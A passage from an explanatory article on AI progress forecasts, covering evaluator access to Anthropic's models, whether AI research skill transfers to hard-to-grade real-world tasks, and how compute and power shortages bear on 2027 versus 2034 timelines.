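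However, outsiders may not be able to tell, because Anthropic decides what to publish and, according to Mother Jones, access for groups like METR still depends on company policy. But Anthropic has promised six METR staff access similar to an employee's.

**Does skill transfer?** The AI Futures Project treats the step from a superhuman AI researcher to TED-AI as one more research problem, which will be solved sooner as research speeds up. Tadepalli finds it plausible that hard-to-grade work will hold AI back, though he hasn't settled on a view. People who expect later dates often argue that progress in other fields needs data from those fields. An AI learning to negotiate wage agreements, for example, might have to wait months for each result, and better programming wouldn't make the negotiations more frequent.

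Christiano replies that superintelligence will learn well from real-world experience, so it will need less of it. A person can become a competent negotiator after a few dozen negotiations, so a good enough learner can't need an enormous amount of data. Nobody has shown that automating AI research would produce such a learner. Evidence for this in 2027 would be rapid improvement on tasks that developers hadn't trained for and couldn't grade automatically, such as METR's test of designing evaluations.

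A shortage of power, memory or money matters less for a forecast of 2027 than for one of 2034, because the large sites under construction should allow models to keep improving through 2027. After that, a shortage would slow progress most if research depends heavily on experiments, and much less if AI can find better methods with the chips it already has. Alexander's 2028 bottleneck is therefore closely related to Tadepalli's point about chips for experiments. Evidence that extra chips drove Anthropic's acceleration would also be a reason to expect a bigger slowdown when chips run short.
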